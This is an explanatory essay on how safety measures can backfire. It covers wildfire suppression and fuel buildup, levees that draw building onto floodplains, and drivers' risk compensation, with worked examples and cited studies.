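Over two days in 1910, exceptional winds drove a fire across 1.2 million hectares of forest in Idaho and Montana. The United States responded with a policy of aggressive suppression, according to *Examining Historical and Current Mixed-Severity Fire Regimes*. In 1935 the US Forest Service adopted the 10 a.m. rule, which required crews to put out every fire by 10 a.m. on the day after it was reported. Chaney (2026), in *Full fire suppression by 10 a.m. Outdated rule returns — sort of*, writes that the plan backfired by leaving forests full of debris that fed more dangerous fires.

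The Forest Service gave up the rule in the 1970s, and federal agencies slowly began to light some fires on purpose and to let some lightning fires in remote places burn under supervision. They still put out nearly all other fires. The Forest Service stops almost 99% of fires before they reach 300 acres (about 120 hectares), according to *The fire suppression bias*. The remaining 1% account for 98% of the area burned.

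### Fuel accumulation and suppression bias

In a dry pine forest, a low fire burns through grass and fallen needles. It kills saplings but spares the big trees, whose thick bark protects them. If a crew puts that fire out, the needles and dead branches stay on the ground and more fall every year. The saplings grow tall enough to carry flames into the treetops. When a fire escapes control, it burns hotter and is harder to stop. "The more you make fire go away, the more fuel accumulates," said David Calkin, a former Forest Service researcher, in an Associated Press story by Bellisle and Brown (2026), *Trump administration seeks to stomp out all fires quickly*. This fuel accumulation takes years or decades.

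The second mechanism works immediately and needs no change in the forest. Crews can usually stop a fire with low flames in mild weather, but not one that a strong wind is pushing through the treetops. The fires that escape are therefore mostly extreme ones. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) calls this the suppression bias. Similarly, when family doctors get better at treating mild pneumonia at home, the average pneumonia patient in hospital is sicker, though nobody's pneumonia has got worse.

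Kreider and colleagues compare the overall result to the over-prescription of antibiotics. The comparison only partly fits the suppression bias. Suppression removes mild fires much as antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria, but the resistant bacteria then multiply in the space left behind. Putting out mild fires makes extreme ones more common only if fuel accumulates as a result.

### Five policies for the same fires

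The suppression bias is hard to measure in real forests because crews fight fires almost everywhere, even in remote wilderness, leaving virtually no landscape without suppression for comparison. Kreider and colleagues therefore simulated fires with a computer model. Each fire starts on a random day of a 150-day season, on a uniform slope with continuous fuel, and has its own sequence of daily wind and moisture. It spreads as an ellipse that becomes longer and narrower in stronger wind.

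The researchers then simulated the same fire, in the same weather, under five policies. Under the first, nobody fights it. The next three represent conventional firefighting, with crews reaching the fire after four hours (moderate effort), two hours (high effort) or one hour (maximum effort). Crews are more likely to stop the fire if it is still small and not very intense. If it escapes, they keep fighting it, with less success where it burns more intensely. The fifth policy, "progressive" suppression, reverses the usual priorities. Crews let new fires spread and then put more effort into the intense parts than the mild ones, up to the intensity at which crews can no longer have any effect.

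To compare the effects of firefighting with those of climate change and fuel accumulation, Kreider and colleagues varied either the dryness of the air or the amount of fuel on the ground while holding the other constant. Each range had 25 levels and covered 240 years of projected change. With 1,000 ignitions, five policies and 40 repetitions at each level, they simulated 5 million fires for each range. They scored severity from 0 for unburned ground to 3 for the most severe burning, based on how much vegetation and organic soil the fire consumed or killed, and counted scores of about 2.25 or more as high severity.

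Under maximum suppression, the share of each fire that burned at high severity averaged more than twice what it was with no suppression. Average severity rose by 0.21 points across the range of dryness, as much as 102 years of climate change would have added to unsuppressed fires. It rose by 0.22 points across the range of fuel, as much as 102 years of fuel accumulation would have added. The table gives the main results for three of the policies.

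| Policy | Average severity compared with no suppression | Equivalent shift in climate | Burned area doubles as air dries | Burned area doubles as fuel builds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | | | Every 39 years | Every 94 years |
| Maximum suppression | +0.21 | 102 years later | Every 14 years | Every 19 years |
| Progressive suppression | −0.04 | 17 years earlier | Every 44 years | Every 133 years |

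The doubling times describe growth from a much lower starting point, because maximum suppression keeps nearly all fires small. A suppressed fire in this model is the same fire minus whatever the crews put out, so it can never burn more ground than the unsuppressed version. The area burned under suppression grows faster because crews become less effective as conditions worsen, and the total approaches what would have burned without them. Firefighting therefore becomes less beneficial but not harmful. Kreider and colleagues still reasonably worry about the speed of the increase, since people adapt to the fires they are used to.

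These results come from a model, and some of its simplifications matter. No fire affects the fuel available to a later one, so the model measures the suppression bias alone and leaves out the fuel buildup that firefighting causes. Kreider and colleagues think this probably makes their estimate of the total effect conservative. The figure of 102 years of climate change assumes very high greenhouse gas emissions, and slower warming would take longer to cause the same rise in severity. The simulated landscape also has no roads or bare rock, which may exaggerate how far fires spread when nobody fights them. The model still reproduces the lopsided pattern of real fires. The largest 1% of fires made up 91% of the burned area under maximum suppression, up from 4% with no suppression and close to the 98% in American records.

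### Why a higher average can mislead

An invented example separates the two mechanisms. Suppose a region without firefighters has a hundred fires a year. Ninety start in mild weather, cover 100 hectares each and burn 20% of that ground severely. Ten start in hot, windy weather, cover 5,000 hectares each and burn 60% of it severely. The region then hires crews who stop all ninety mild-weather fires and none of the others.

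| | Area burned (hectares) | Severely burned (hectares) | Share burned severely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No firefighters | 59,000 | 31,800 | 54% |
| Crews stop the ninety mild fires | 50,000 | 30,000 | 60% |
| Later, extra fuel makes each large fire 10% bigger | 55,000 | 33,000 | 60% |

The suppression bias raises average severity from 54% to 60% as soon as the crews start work, but 1,800 fewer hectares burn severely, so the region is better off. In the last row, years of unburned fuel have made the large fires bigger. Average severity is still 60%, but more ground burns severely than if the region had never hired crews, which makes this a reversal. Average severity is therefore a poor guide to whether firefighting has backfired.

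In this example, the large fires need to grow by only 6% to wipe out the gain, because the mild fires did little severe damage to begin with. But real crews also catch some fires that would have become large. If they stopped one fire a year that would have grown to 5,000 hectares, the remaining ten would have to grow by 16% before the region was worse off. Whether the region ends up worse off therefore depends heavily on how many large fires crews prevent, which nobody can count directly.

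### Four centuries of fire scars

Tree rings provide the best field evidence on fuel accumulation. A low fire often wounds a tree without killing it, and the position of the scar in the growth rings shows the year of the fire. A tree with several scars must have survived several fires.

The Jemez Mountains of northern New Mexico have the densest collection of fire-scar records in North America, with more than 1,200 scarred trees at 110 sites. In *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries*, Wion, Stevens and colleagues (2026) counted 102 years between 1508 and 1899 in which fire scarred at least a tenth of the sites. The typical gap between those years was three years, and the longest was twelve. The next significant fire after 1899 came 78 years later.

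When large fires returned, they killed much of the forest. Between 1995 and 2024, about 61,000 of the landscape's 240,000 hectares burned at high severity, most of them in a single fire in 2011. Severe fire burned 35 of the 110 sites, where groups of trees had survived repeated fires for centuries. Shrubs and grass have taken over much of the burned ground, which is often too far from living pines for their seeds to reach. Wion and colleagues project that half of the dry conifer forest will remain in 2055 if losses continue at this rate.

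Scientists can only sample places where old trees survived, so the record might overlook severe fires that wiped out other sites. Wion and colleagues tested this by placing patches of severe fire, as large as modern ones, at random across the map. No arrangement left all the sites intact, and on average the simulated fires destroyed 38% of them in any 30-year period. By a rough calculation, if every 30-year period since 1508 had destroyed 32% of sites, as the latest one did, fewer than one site in a hundred would have lasted until 1899, and researchers would have struggled to find 110 to sample.

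Firefighting was only part of the cause. Wion and colleagues also blame livestock, which ate the grass that used to carry low fires, and the loss of burning by Indigenous people. The regular fires had already stopped by 1900, a decade before the disaster that led to the national policy, so firefighters probably did more to prolong the absence of fire than to start it. The climate has also warmed. If the purpose was to keep the forest standing, excluding fire from the Jemez Mountains seems to have had the opposite effect, but nobody has worked out how much of the forest loss is due to fire crews.

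Suppression looks less like a failure if its purpose was to reduce the area burned. *A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests* (Parks, Guiterman and colleagues, 2025) compared fires from 1984 to 2022 with scars from before 1880 at more than 1,800 sites. In 2020, a record year by modern standards, 6% of the sites burned, which was the historical average. In 1748, 29% burned. Many North American forests still have less fire than they used to, even after recent increases, but the fires they do have are often more severe than any in the record. Record burned area is therefore the wrong measure to cite as proof that suppression failed.

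Suppression can also greatly reduce the area burned. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* reports a simulation of Mediterranean landscapes in which a worse climate with no firefighting raised the burned area by up to 64%, while strong active suppression cut it by up to about 89%.

Putting out fires can leave fuel close to where people live. In Canada's northern forests, *Fire deficit increases wildfire risk for many communities* found that 74% of communities were surrounded mainly by older forest, with at most a tenth of it burned in the previous 30 years. A fire that escapes the crews is more dangerous to those communities, though the same crews have kept earlier fires away from them. People may also build more homes near forests because they trust the crews.

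### Where fuel accumulation explains less

Putting out small fires doesn't explain severe fires in every landscape. Wion and colleagues point out that high-elevation spruce and fir forests have always burned rarely and severely. So have many forests of lodgepole pine, a tree with some cones that open in the heat of a fire. Fires in these forests are often a century or more apart naturally, so a century of firefighting has had little chance to change how often they burn, and a severe fire there isn't evidence that firefighting has backfired.

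Chaparral, the dense shrubland of southern California, is a clearer exception. It burns almost completely whenever it burns, with or without firefighters, and hot autumn winds can drive fire through fairly young shrubs as well as old ones. People start so many fires that much of it now burns more often than it used to, and frequent fires can replace the native shrubs with weeds that burn even more easily. Letting more of it burn would add to this damage.

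Even in dry conifer forests, researchers disagree about how far the New Mexico pattern extends. Some argue that many of these forests always had a mix of mild and severe fire. *Are High-Severity Fires Burning at Much Higher Rates Recently than Historically* (2015) lists studies that found an increase in severely burned area in the southern Rockies and in parts of Arizona and New Mexico, but no significant rise in the northern Rockies or the Pacific Northwest. In California's Sierra Nevada, an early analysis found an increase, but a later one with more complete data did not. Those studies came before the enormous fires of 2020, so they are weak evidence about fires today, but they are a good reason not to extend the Jemez result to the whole West.

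Climate is the other main cause. In 2016 John Abatzoglou and Park Williams estimated that human-caused warming had added 4.2 million hectares of forest fire in the western United States since 1984, nearly doubling the area that would otherwise have burned. Most of the other half would have burned even if past firefighting had not let fuel build up. No one can neatly divide the damage between warming and fuel, because each makes the other's effect worse. Suppose that dry weather alone would raise the burned area from 100 hectares to 200, and extra fuel alone would raise it to 150. Together they might raise it to 300. Taking away the dry weather would then save 150 hectares and taking away the extra fuel would save 100. Those savings add up to 250 hectares, more than the 200-hectare increase.

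### Thinning and prescribed burning

If fuel buildup makes fires worse, removing fuel should make them milder. Foresters remove it by thinning (cutting small trees) or by prescribed burning (deliberately lighting a fire in weather that should keep the flames low).

The evidence that this works is good. In 2024, Kimberley Davis and colleagues pooled studies from conifer forests in the western United States and found that later wildfires were 62 to 72% less severe where foresters had used prescribed fire, with or without thinning, than on untreated land. Thinning alone did less, since it leaves the needles and branches on the ground. The benefit shrank by more than half after ten years, so foresters have to repeat the treatment. These results support the fuel mechanism more directly than any tree-ring record, because they show how wildfires burn after people have changed the fuel. The Washington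 Post's *Why setting forest fires on purpose prevents extreme blazes* (2026) reports that a newer study had a similar finding and that intentional and low-severity fires also reduce toxic smoke over time.

Prescribed burning has its own risks. The Cerro Grande fire of 2000, one of the large modern fires in the Jemez Mountains, began as a prescribed burn that escaped and spread into the town of Los Alamos. Burning more often also produces light smoke more often, even if it prevents some of the heavy smoke from large wildfires.

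Progressive suppression would get some of the same benefit from fires that start by themselves. Kreider and colleagues concede that it may not always be practical or safe, and that there will be fewer opportunities to use it as forests dry out and people build more in them. They found that even moving from maximum to moderate suppression greatly reduced the bias, so land managers could fight fires aggressively near towns and less aggressively in remote areas.

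### The return of full suppression in 2026

US policy has recently moved the other way. In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Interior and Agriculture departments to consolidate their fire programmes as far as practical. OPB's *As potentially significant season kicks off* (2026) reports that Congress refused to fund a merger that included the Forest Service, which has the largest federal firefighting force. The Interior Department still combined its own crews into a new US Wildland Fire Service in January 2026.

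On April 8, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told senior officials to presume "a full suppression strategy" for every wildfire on the department's land, according to a leaked memo reported by Richards (2026) in *Burgum's wildfire mandate*. Three weeks later, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins said the Forest Service would continue its own full suppression strategy. USDA's *Secretary of Agriculture Issues 2026 Wildfire Readiness Memorandum* (2026) also directs the Forest Service to help remove barriers to prescribed fire, which would restore some of the mild burning that suppression prevents. But the area where the Forest Service reduced fuel fell by 35% in 2025, after budget and staff cuts, according to Juhlin (2026) in *Forest Service fuel treatments dropped by 35% in 2025*.

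Burgum argued that in a year with so little snow and rain, a small fire could explode into a dangerous one. Brian Fennessy, who heads the new fire service, asked critics where in the West they would want fire on the ground, as Richards reported in *Trump's fire chief defends crackdown on letting wildfires burn* (2026). A recent example supports Burgum and Fennessy. In July 2025 the National Park Service tried to confine a lightning fire on the North Rim of the Grand Canyon instead of putting it out at once, and when the wind rose, the fire destroyed the historic lodge.

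The order changes less than it seems to, because the four agencies that supplied the new service's crews already extinguished 98% of their fires, Bellisle and Brown report. But the remaining 2% include remote fires that managers would once have let burn to clear out fuel. Fighting them also puts crews at risk. After three federal firefighters died in Colorado in June, Timothy Ingalsbee, a former firefighter who runs an advocacy group, asked what had been at stake that justified sending them in. Officials had not yet explained the crew's objective.

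*Firefighting resources are 'critically low' in record fire year* (Rahim, 2026) reports that wildfires had burned 7.3 million acres (about 3 million hectares) across the United States by August 18, the most by that date in records that begin in 1994. The average is 4.3 million acres. Federal coordinators could no longer fill every request for crews and equipment. Oregon finished the season with a state record of more than 2.5 million acres burned. Its forestry department attributed the record to low snowpack, drought, lightning and wind, according to KEPW's *Record-breaking fire season comes to a close* (2026).

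Fuel doesn't build up in four months, and the drought would have made 2026 a bad year under any policy, so we can't conclude that the new policy backfired. One season also can't show that full suppression works, because nobody knows how many of the fires that crews stopped would have become large.

The danger comes from repeating the order. Putting out a fire in a dry summer protects people now, but the extra fuel becomes a problem for someone else years later. Officials who decide one season at a time will therefore nearly always choose suppression, much as each farmer does best by relying on the neighbours' refuges. Some wildfire experts fear that Burgum's memo signals a lasting retreat from letting any fires burn. Putting out every fire does little harm in a severe drought, because few fires are safe to leave alone. Many more are safe to leave in a wet year, and if crews put those out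 too, the fuel will still be there in the next drought.

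## Levees that draw people and property into danger

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it. It stops small floods, but the largest ones still get through. If enough people and property move onto the protected land, one of these rare floods could do more damage than all the small ones the levee prevented. Putting out small forest fires carries a similar risk, because it lets fuel build up for the large fires that crews can't stop.

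The American geographer Gilbert White described this problem in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945). Researchers now call it the levee effect. The broader term "safe development paradox" also covers insurance, building codes and hazard maps, which can encourage people to build in dangerous places by making those places seem safe.

### From fewer floods to higher levees

On an unprotected floodplain, streets flood every few years, so residents know the danger. After a levee is built, decades can pass without a flood. Residents stop preparing, and land that used to be too wet becomes attractive to builders. Eventually a flood overtops the levee or breaks through it, and there is more for it to destroy. The owners then want a higher levee, a government can easily justify the cost because so much property is now at stake, and the process starts again.

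*An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended consequences* of flood protection distinguishes two changes in this loop. Protection can increase exposure (the people and property that a flood would harm), and it can make people complacent. Each needs its own evidence, because a town can grow quickly and still be well prepared.

*Short-term optimization, long-term vulnerability* (Ishiwatari, Fukuwatari and Kawasaki, 2026) describes the full cycle in New Orleans. Federal flood protection allowed the city to spread over vulnerable ground between the 1950s and the 1990s. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in 2005, and engineers then reinforced the levees.

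White returned to the subject in 1958 with five colleagues. *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, in Resources, reports that they found average annual flood losses in the United States had kept rising since 1936, even though the country had spent $4 billion to reduce the danger. American cities were also growing, and losses might have risen faster without the spending, so the figures don't prove that it backfired. White's team also noticed that developers moved onto floodplains before engineers had started the promised works, so a before-and-after comparison that starts when the levee is finished would miss that building.

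### Expected annual damage

To find out whether a levee has backfired, you have to weigh frequent small losses against rare large ones. Engineers use expected annual damage, the average loss per year over a very long period. They multiply the yearly probability of each size of flood by the loss it would cause, and then add up the results:

expected annual damage = sum over all flood sizes of (yearly probability × loss)

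Suppose a town has $100 million of property and loses 10% of it in a flood that has a 1-in-20 chance of happening each year. Its expected annual damage is $10 million ÷ 20, or $0.5 million. The town then builds a levee that keeps out all floods smaller than a 1-in-100-year flood. When the levee breaks, the water is deep and sudden and destroys 30% of the property, so expected annual damage is $30 million ÷ 100, or $0.3 million. The levee saves $0.2 million a year if the town stays the same size. The table shows what happens if the town grows.

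| Property behind the levee | Expected annual damage | Saving compared with $0.5 million | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0.30 million | $0.20 million | 0% |
| $130 million | $0.39 million | $0.11 million | 45% |
| $167 million | $0.50 million | None | 100% |
| $200 million | $0.60 million | −$0.10 million | 150% |

Damage exceeds its old level once property has grown by more than 67%. But this is a reversal only if the town would not have grown without the levee. If property would have reached $150 million anyway, the unprotected town would now be losing $0.75 million a year. The levee would have increased losses only if it had attracted enough building to bring the total above $250 million.

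The example also leaves out what the 1-in-100-year flood would have done to the unprotected town. Suppose it would have destroyed 30% of the property there too. In an average century, the town would have had four floods costing $10 million each and one costing $30 million, an average of $0.7 million a year. Property would then have to grow by 133%, not 67%, to cancel the levee's benefit. Small changes in assumptions about rare floods, which engineers know least about, can therefore determine whether a levee appears to have backfired.

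### Higher water for the neighbours

A levee can also increase flood damage without attracting new residents. When it keeps a river off its floodplain, the same water has to pass through a narrower space, so the river rises higher. The water that the levee kept out may then flood people across the river or upstream. This is closer to what Tenner calls a rearranging effect, because the levee moves the flood somewhere else.

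The Sny Island levee district protects about 460 square kilometres of floodplain along the upper Mississippi. According to PreventionWeb, residents on the Missouri side complained that the district had raised its levees above the authorised height and that its farmland stayed dry while theirs flooded. A computer model from the US Army Corps of Engineers later provided some support for their complaints.

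Pinter, Huthoff and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling residual flood risk behind levees, Upper Mississippi River, USA*, estimated the levees' savings and costs. They simulated floods of several sizes with and without the levees, including floods in which the levees broke. An earlier conference paper, *Integrated Hydraulic and Economic Modeling of Flood Inundation and Levee Impacts* (2014), explains that they estimated the damage building by building and added losses to crops and utilities. The levees' benefit is the expected annual damage without them minus the expected annual damage with them.

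That benefit is at least $51.1 million a year, mostly to farming. But the levees also raise flood levels by an average of 1.2 to 1.5 metres. At Hannibal, Missouri, the increase is as much as 2.4 metres, according to UC Davis' *Behind the Levee*.

Pinter and colleagues also found that up to 31% of the homes and 22% of the commercial buildings behind the levees face more flood damage than they would without levees. These buildings stand on higher ground at the inland edge of the floodplain, where water rarely reached before the levees were built. The levees make the river higher by the time it breaks through, so the water can reach the buildings.

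The extra damage to all these buildings is only $562,500 a year, about 1% of what the levees save. So the levees are very good for the district as a whole, even though they are bad for many of the owners behind them. But the $562,500 excludes the harm to places such as Hannibal, so it doesn't show whether the levees benefit the entire river valley.

The Sny Island results also don't test White's loop, because the model compares the same buildings with and without levees. Its results would be the same even if the levees had never drawn anyone to the district.

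### Do levees attract building?

The largest test of whether levees attract building comes from the United States. In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023) combined records of thousands of levee systems with about 70 years of annual land-use maps. They aligned the data by each levee's year of construction and compared how fast urban land spread before and after that year, both behind the levees and in the surrounding counties.

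Growth sped up more behind the levees than in the surrounding counties, especially in the central and western United States. In some counties, though, urban growth slowed after the levee was built. The comparison with surrounding areas accounts for a general building boom, but it can't rule out that towns build levees where they already expect to grow, or that developers move in early, as White's team saw them do.

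When a levee speeds up building, the total built area also rises by a smaller percentage than the rate of building does. Suppose a floodplain has 100 hectares of buildings and would gain 2 hectares a year without a levee, but gains 3 hectares a year with one, or 50% more. After thirty years it has 190 hectares of buildings instead of 160, an increase of only 19%. If property value rose in proportion, the increase would be far below the 67% needed to cancel the levee's benefit in the worked example. Ding and colleagues note that they measured urban expansion and not the risk that goes with it.

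*Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses* (Longenecker, 2019), a doctoral thesis at the University of Colorado, uses property-tax records from several American cities, which give each home's year of construction and its value in 2014. For each levee, Longenecker compared the protected homes built before it with those built after it, then subtracted the change over the same years in homes that it didn't protect.

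The results differ from place to place:

- In Burlington, Iowa, there was no levee effect. Homes behind the levees made up a steady 0.6% or so of the county's total home value.
- In Tulsa, Oklahoma, engineers finished three levees in 1944 and 1945. Homes built behind them between 1941 and 1952 were worth about $8,000 more, on average, than homes built on the same land in the previous twelve years. Elsewhere in the county, the later homes were worth about $25,000 less than the earlier ones.
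- At Haikey Creek, also in the Tulsa area, developers built homes on the floodplain first, in about 1970. The levee came afterwards.
- In Natomas, part of Sacramento, California, the number of homes behind the levees tripled between 2000 and 2014.

Longenecker considers a levee effect plausible in Tulsa, but the evidence is weak. The 2014 value of a house built in 1945 is a poor measure of what buyers thought of the levee when it was new. Higher home values also don't mean that there were more homes. The protected areas' share of Tulsa County's home value fell from about 2% around 1930 to about 1% in the 2000s.

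Natomas is a much more convincing example. Nicholas Pinter, who led the Sny Island research, called it a "field-of-dreams levee" in an interview with UC Davis, meaning that people built the levee first and the town afterwards. He thinks a levee makes sense if the property behind it is concentrated, valuable and already there. Downtown Sacramento meets all three conditions, but Natomas was largely undeveloped.

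Across Longenecker's study areas, the total value of homes exposed to flooding rose, but it stayed roughly constant as a share of all homes, as we would expect if the cities were simply growing. Levees can attract building, as they did in Natomas, but many towns behind levees would have grown anyway.

### Are people behind levees less prepared?

Risk compensation occurs when people take fewer precautions because they feel protected. It is easier to study in drivers than in towns that flood once in a generation. Bangladesh offers one of the few good comparisons, because areas with different levels of flood protection have existed side by side along the Jamuna River since the 1960s. *The levee effect along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh* (2019) compares these areas. A long embankment runs along the west bank, and the government has maintained some parts better than others. The east bank has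 no such embankment.

More people have settled behind the embankment. Shahjadpur, on the protected bank, has 1,730 people per square kilometre, and its density has been rising by 22 a year. Unprotected Nagarpur has 1,100, and its density has been rising by 10 a year.

The Jamuna reached a record height in 2017. In the countryside, about three people per 100,000 died in the protected area and one per 100,000 in the unprotected area, although the flood covered similar shares of both. In the towns, two people per 100,000 died where protection was stronger and one per 100,000 where it was weaker.

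Those rates are weaker evidence of complacency than they seem because they are based on only a few deaths. The protected rural area had about 111,000 people and the unprotected one about 146,000, so the comparison is between roughly three deaths and one or two. A single capsized boat could explain the difference. The areas also differed in literacy and other respects. The population figures are better evidence that protection attracts people, though migrants may also have had few other places to go.

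Floods in Bangladesh have become much less deadly. The 2017 flood broke the water-level record set in 1988 and damaged about 700,000 houses, but the national death toll was 147. Better forecasts and warnings, education, and people's experience of earlier floods have all helped. Researchers have found similar declines in flood losses in other countries, so exposure can grow while total harm falls. But the decline tends to be weaker where structural protection is very strong, as one would expect from White's argument.

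Evidence from Australia on whether flood protection makes people complacent is mixed. *Flood levee influences on community preparedness* examined flood preparedness and building in Lismore, a New South Wales town with a history of flooding and levee construction. People behind levees tend to take fewer precautions than people on unprotected floodplains. But in Brisbane, a dam did not make the residents below it feel safe, and they remembered past floods and kept preparing for the next one. Complacency therefore seems to depend partly on how long ago the last disaster was, and a very good levee lengthens the time between disasters.

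### A century on the Shinano

The best-documented case of the whole loop involves diversion channels rather than a levee. Ishiwatari and colleagues traced a century of decisions about the Shinano, Japan's longest river, which reaches the sea at the city of Niigata.

In 1924 engineers completed the Okozu Diversion Channel, which carries floodwater to the sea well upstream of the city. The danger of flooding seemed to be gone, so the local government filled in about 190 hectares of the river in the 1930s and 1940s and sold much of the new land to developers. The land reclaimed in 1933 and 1934 had cost 3.3 million yen and was worth about 50 million.

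But the work narrowed the river from 800 metres to 273, which cut the flow it could carry from about 4,500 cubic metres per second to 1,530. The designers had chosen the lower figure to match a flood in 1925. Floods in 1978, 2004 and 2011 exceeded it, and the largest reached 3,386. Niigata escaped because it had opened a second diversion channel, the Sekiya, in 1972.

In 2015 prices and with 4% annual interest, the reclamation cost 223 billion yen and the second channel cost 365 billion. The reclaimed land was worth 290 billion. Together, the two projects lost 298 billion yen, or about $2 billion, although the reclamation looked profitable on its own.

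Ishiwatari and colleagues also estimate that the loss would have been far larger, about 12 trillion yen, if Niigata had not built the second channel.

Even the smaller figure is debatable. It counts the entire cost of the Sekiya channel as a result of the narrowing, although the channel also reduces silting at the port, and it is based on the assumption that the original river would have needed little extra work. It includes decades of interest on the cost of the reclamation but only the land's 2015 price, leaving out the benefit people got from using the land before then. However, that price partly reflects roads and buildings that others paid for later.

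The argument against filling in the river is also stronger than the argument against protecting the city. The Okozu channel still protects 210,000 people, and one estimate put its benefit at 4.5 trillion yen. Its success encouraged the bad decision to narrow the river, but officials could have built the channel and left the river at its old width.

### More building, more damage and a net gain

Researchers have mostly looked for extra building, which is easier to measure than extra damage. Of 40 case studies of the levee effect or the broader safe development paradox published by the end of 2023, 30 supported the idea. Nineteen found more development in protected areas, but only nine found greater damage.

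A levee can be worth building even if flood damage rises. In the last row of the worked example, the town has $100 million more property than before and loses an extra $0.1 million a year to floods. If being there instead of at the next-best site is worth just 1% of the new property's value a year, the newcomers gain $1 million a year, and the town is better off as long as the levee costs less than $0.9 million a year. Here too, whether the levee has failed depends on whether its purpose was to reduce flood damage or to make the town better off. Along the Jamuna, protected areas have had more investment and higher farm incomes, and they avoid the damage that ordinary floods do every year.

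According to Resources, White's team accepted that new building on floodplains could be justified if it didn't increase the danger to others and the occupants understood the risk. The first condition rules out levees that push water onto a neighbour. The second is hard to meet if there hasn't been a flood for forty years.

The trade-off looks much worse when flooding behind a levee kills people. In 1964 new levees went up around the Bangladeshi village of Char Jabbar, and many people moved in behind them. A cyclone sent water over the levees in 1970 and killed about 6,000 people. The toll shows that average yearly losses are a poor guide to the worst year, but it doesn't measure the levees' effect, because some of the dead might have been living on another exposed stretch of coast if the levees had never been built.

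### Flood maps, zoning and insurance

Governments can try to break the loop by controlling what people build behind a levee, or by making owners pay for the risk. In the United States, both approaches depend largely on Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maps of the 100-year floodplain, where the chance of a flood is at least 1% in any year and therefore at least 26% over a 30-year mortgage. Building restrictions and flood-insurance requirements apply within this area.

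Some evidence suggests that communities can limit building in flood-prone areas. *Deciphering spatial-temporal dynamics of flood exposure in the United States* reports that the rate of development in flood zones fell steadily from 2001 to 2019. According to The Invading Sea (2024), 74% of American communities have limited new development in floodplains and 87% have limited new housing there. Miyuki Hino, an urban planner who worked on that research, told Route Fifty that the country still builds a lot in floodplains but that the situation is "not as bad as you think" (*The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows*, 2024).

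Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues (2024) argue in *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* that the regulatory floodplain map encourages people to build just outside its boundary, where the rules no longer apply but floods may still reach. They found that 24% of developed land in the counties they studied lies within 250 metres of the floodplain's outer edge. Developed land, which in their data includes developed open space, makes up 15% of that strip, compared with 6% of the floodplain and 4% of the land more than two kilometres away.

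This pattern alone doesn't show that the map is responsible, because people built towns beside rivers long before FEMA existed. Changes over time are better evidence. Between 2001 and 2019, developed land grew by 13% inside the floodplain and by 18% in the strip just outside it. But it grew by 17 to 20% at every distance outside the line, so growth near the edge was not unusually fast. These figures fit a map that modestly discourages building inside the floodplain better than one that draws people to its border. Sanchez and colleagues project that the difference will reverse by 2060, with developed land growing faster inside the floodplain than outside.

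We can learn little from this about land behind levees. If a levee meets FEMA's standard, the agency can take the land behind it off the hazard map. Larry Buss, a flood specialist at the Army Corps of Engineers, explained in *Unnatural Disaster* that floodplain management then ends there and all kinds of new building can follow. Building could therefore fall on the mapped floodplain while booming behind levees. Ding and colleagues did study land behind levees and found that the levee effect has weakened over time. They suggest regulation may be the reason.

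Owners also no longer have to buy flood insurance once FEMA accredits the levee protecting them, which Longenecker considers one of the main ways levees leave owners more vulnerable. The homes at Haikey Creek stand on concrete slabs at ground level, and their owners don't have to buy flood insurance. In Natomas, homes built in the 2000s were worth about $335,000 on average, but a federal policy covers at most $250,000, so even owners who choose to buy one can't insure the full value of an average home.

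Even inexpensive insurance could make buyers take account of the danger. In the worked example, the levee reduces a home's expected loss from 0.5% of its value a year to 0.3%. A fair premium on a $300,000 home would fall from $1,500 a year to $900, before the insurer's costs. The buyer would benefit from the levee and still have a reason to compare the site with higher ground. If insurance is no longer required, many buyers will treat the remaining $900 of annual risk as zero, and taxpayers may have to cover some of the loss after a flood.

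## Safer equipment and riskier behaviour

A driver with better brakes can stop in a shorter distance, or drive faster and stop in the same distance as before. Driving faster cancels the safety gain. This reaction is called risk compensation, and it may also leave people who live behind levees less prepared for a flood.

People surely compensate to some extent for changes in risk. The economist Gordon Tullock imagined fitting every steering wheel with a spike pointed at the driver's chest, which would make almost anyone drive more carefully. On Econlib, the economist David Henderson recalls slowing from between 65 and 70 miles an hour to 55 when he and his wife let their daughter unbuckle her seat belt to fetch a book. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road safety research centre, concluded from a literature review that changes in behaviour sometimes offset the intended effects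 of road safety measures.

### Wilde's fixed level of risk

In 1982 the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a stronger theory, risk homeostasis. He argued that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to stay at it, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. Risk compensation can offset all, part or none of a safety gain, whereas under risk homeostasis people always offset the whole gain in the long run, unless a measure changes how much risk they are willing to accept.

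Wilde's theory is hard to reconcile with American road deaths. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, reports that 28,183 people died in cars and light trucks in 1960 and 21,696 in 2012, although Americans drove four times as far in 2012. Deaths per mile fell by 81%. Deaths per head of population also fell by more than half, from about 16 per 100,000 to 7, so although people might have responded to safer cars by driving more, the extra miles did not cancel out the fall in risk. The theory can still hold if Americans' target level of risk also fell by more than half, but it predicts nothing if the target can be adjusted to fit any result.

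### Peltzman and the first car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have safety features including seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been about 20% higher without them.

The economist Sam Peltzman tested this in 1975. He used data from the years before the rules to estimate how the death rate depended on factors such as income, speed and alcohol, and then projected the death rate forward. The actual rate was about what he projected without the rules, an offset of about 100%. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his most confident conclusion, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate".

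Peltzman found that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians and motorcyclists were killed. He tentatively suggested that drivers who felt safer drove more "intensely". In a longer report of the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), he called the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking, which is a more modest claim than that riskier driving fully offset the safety gains.

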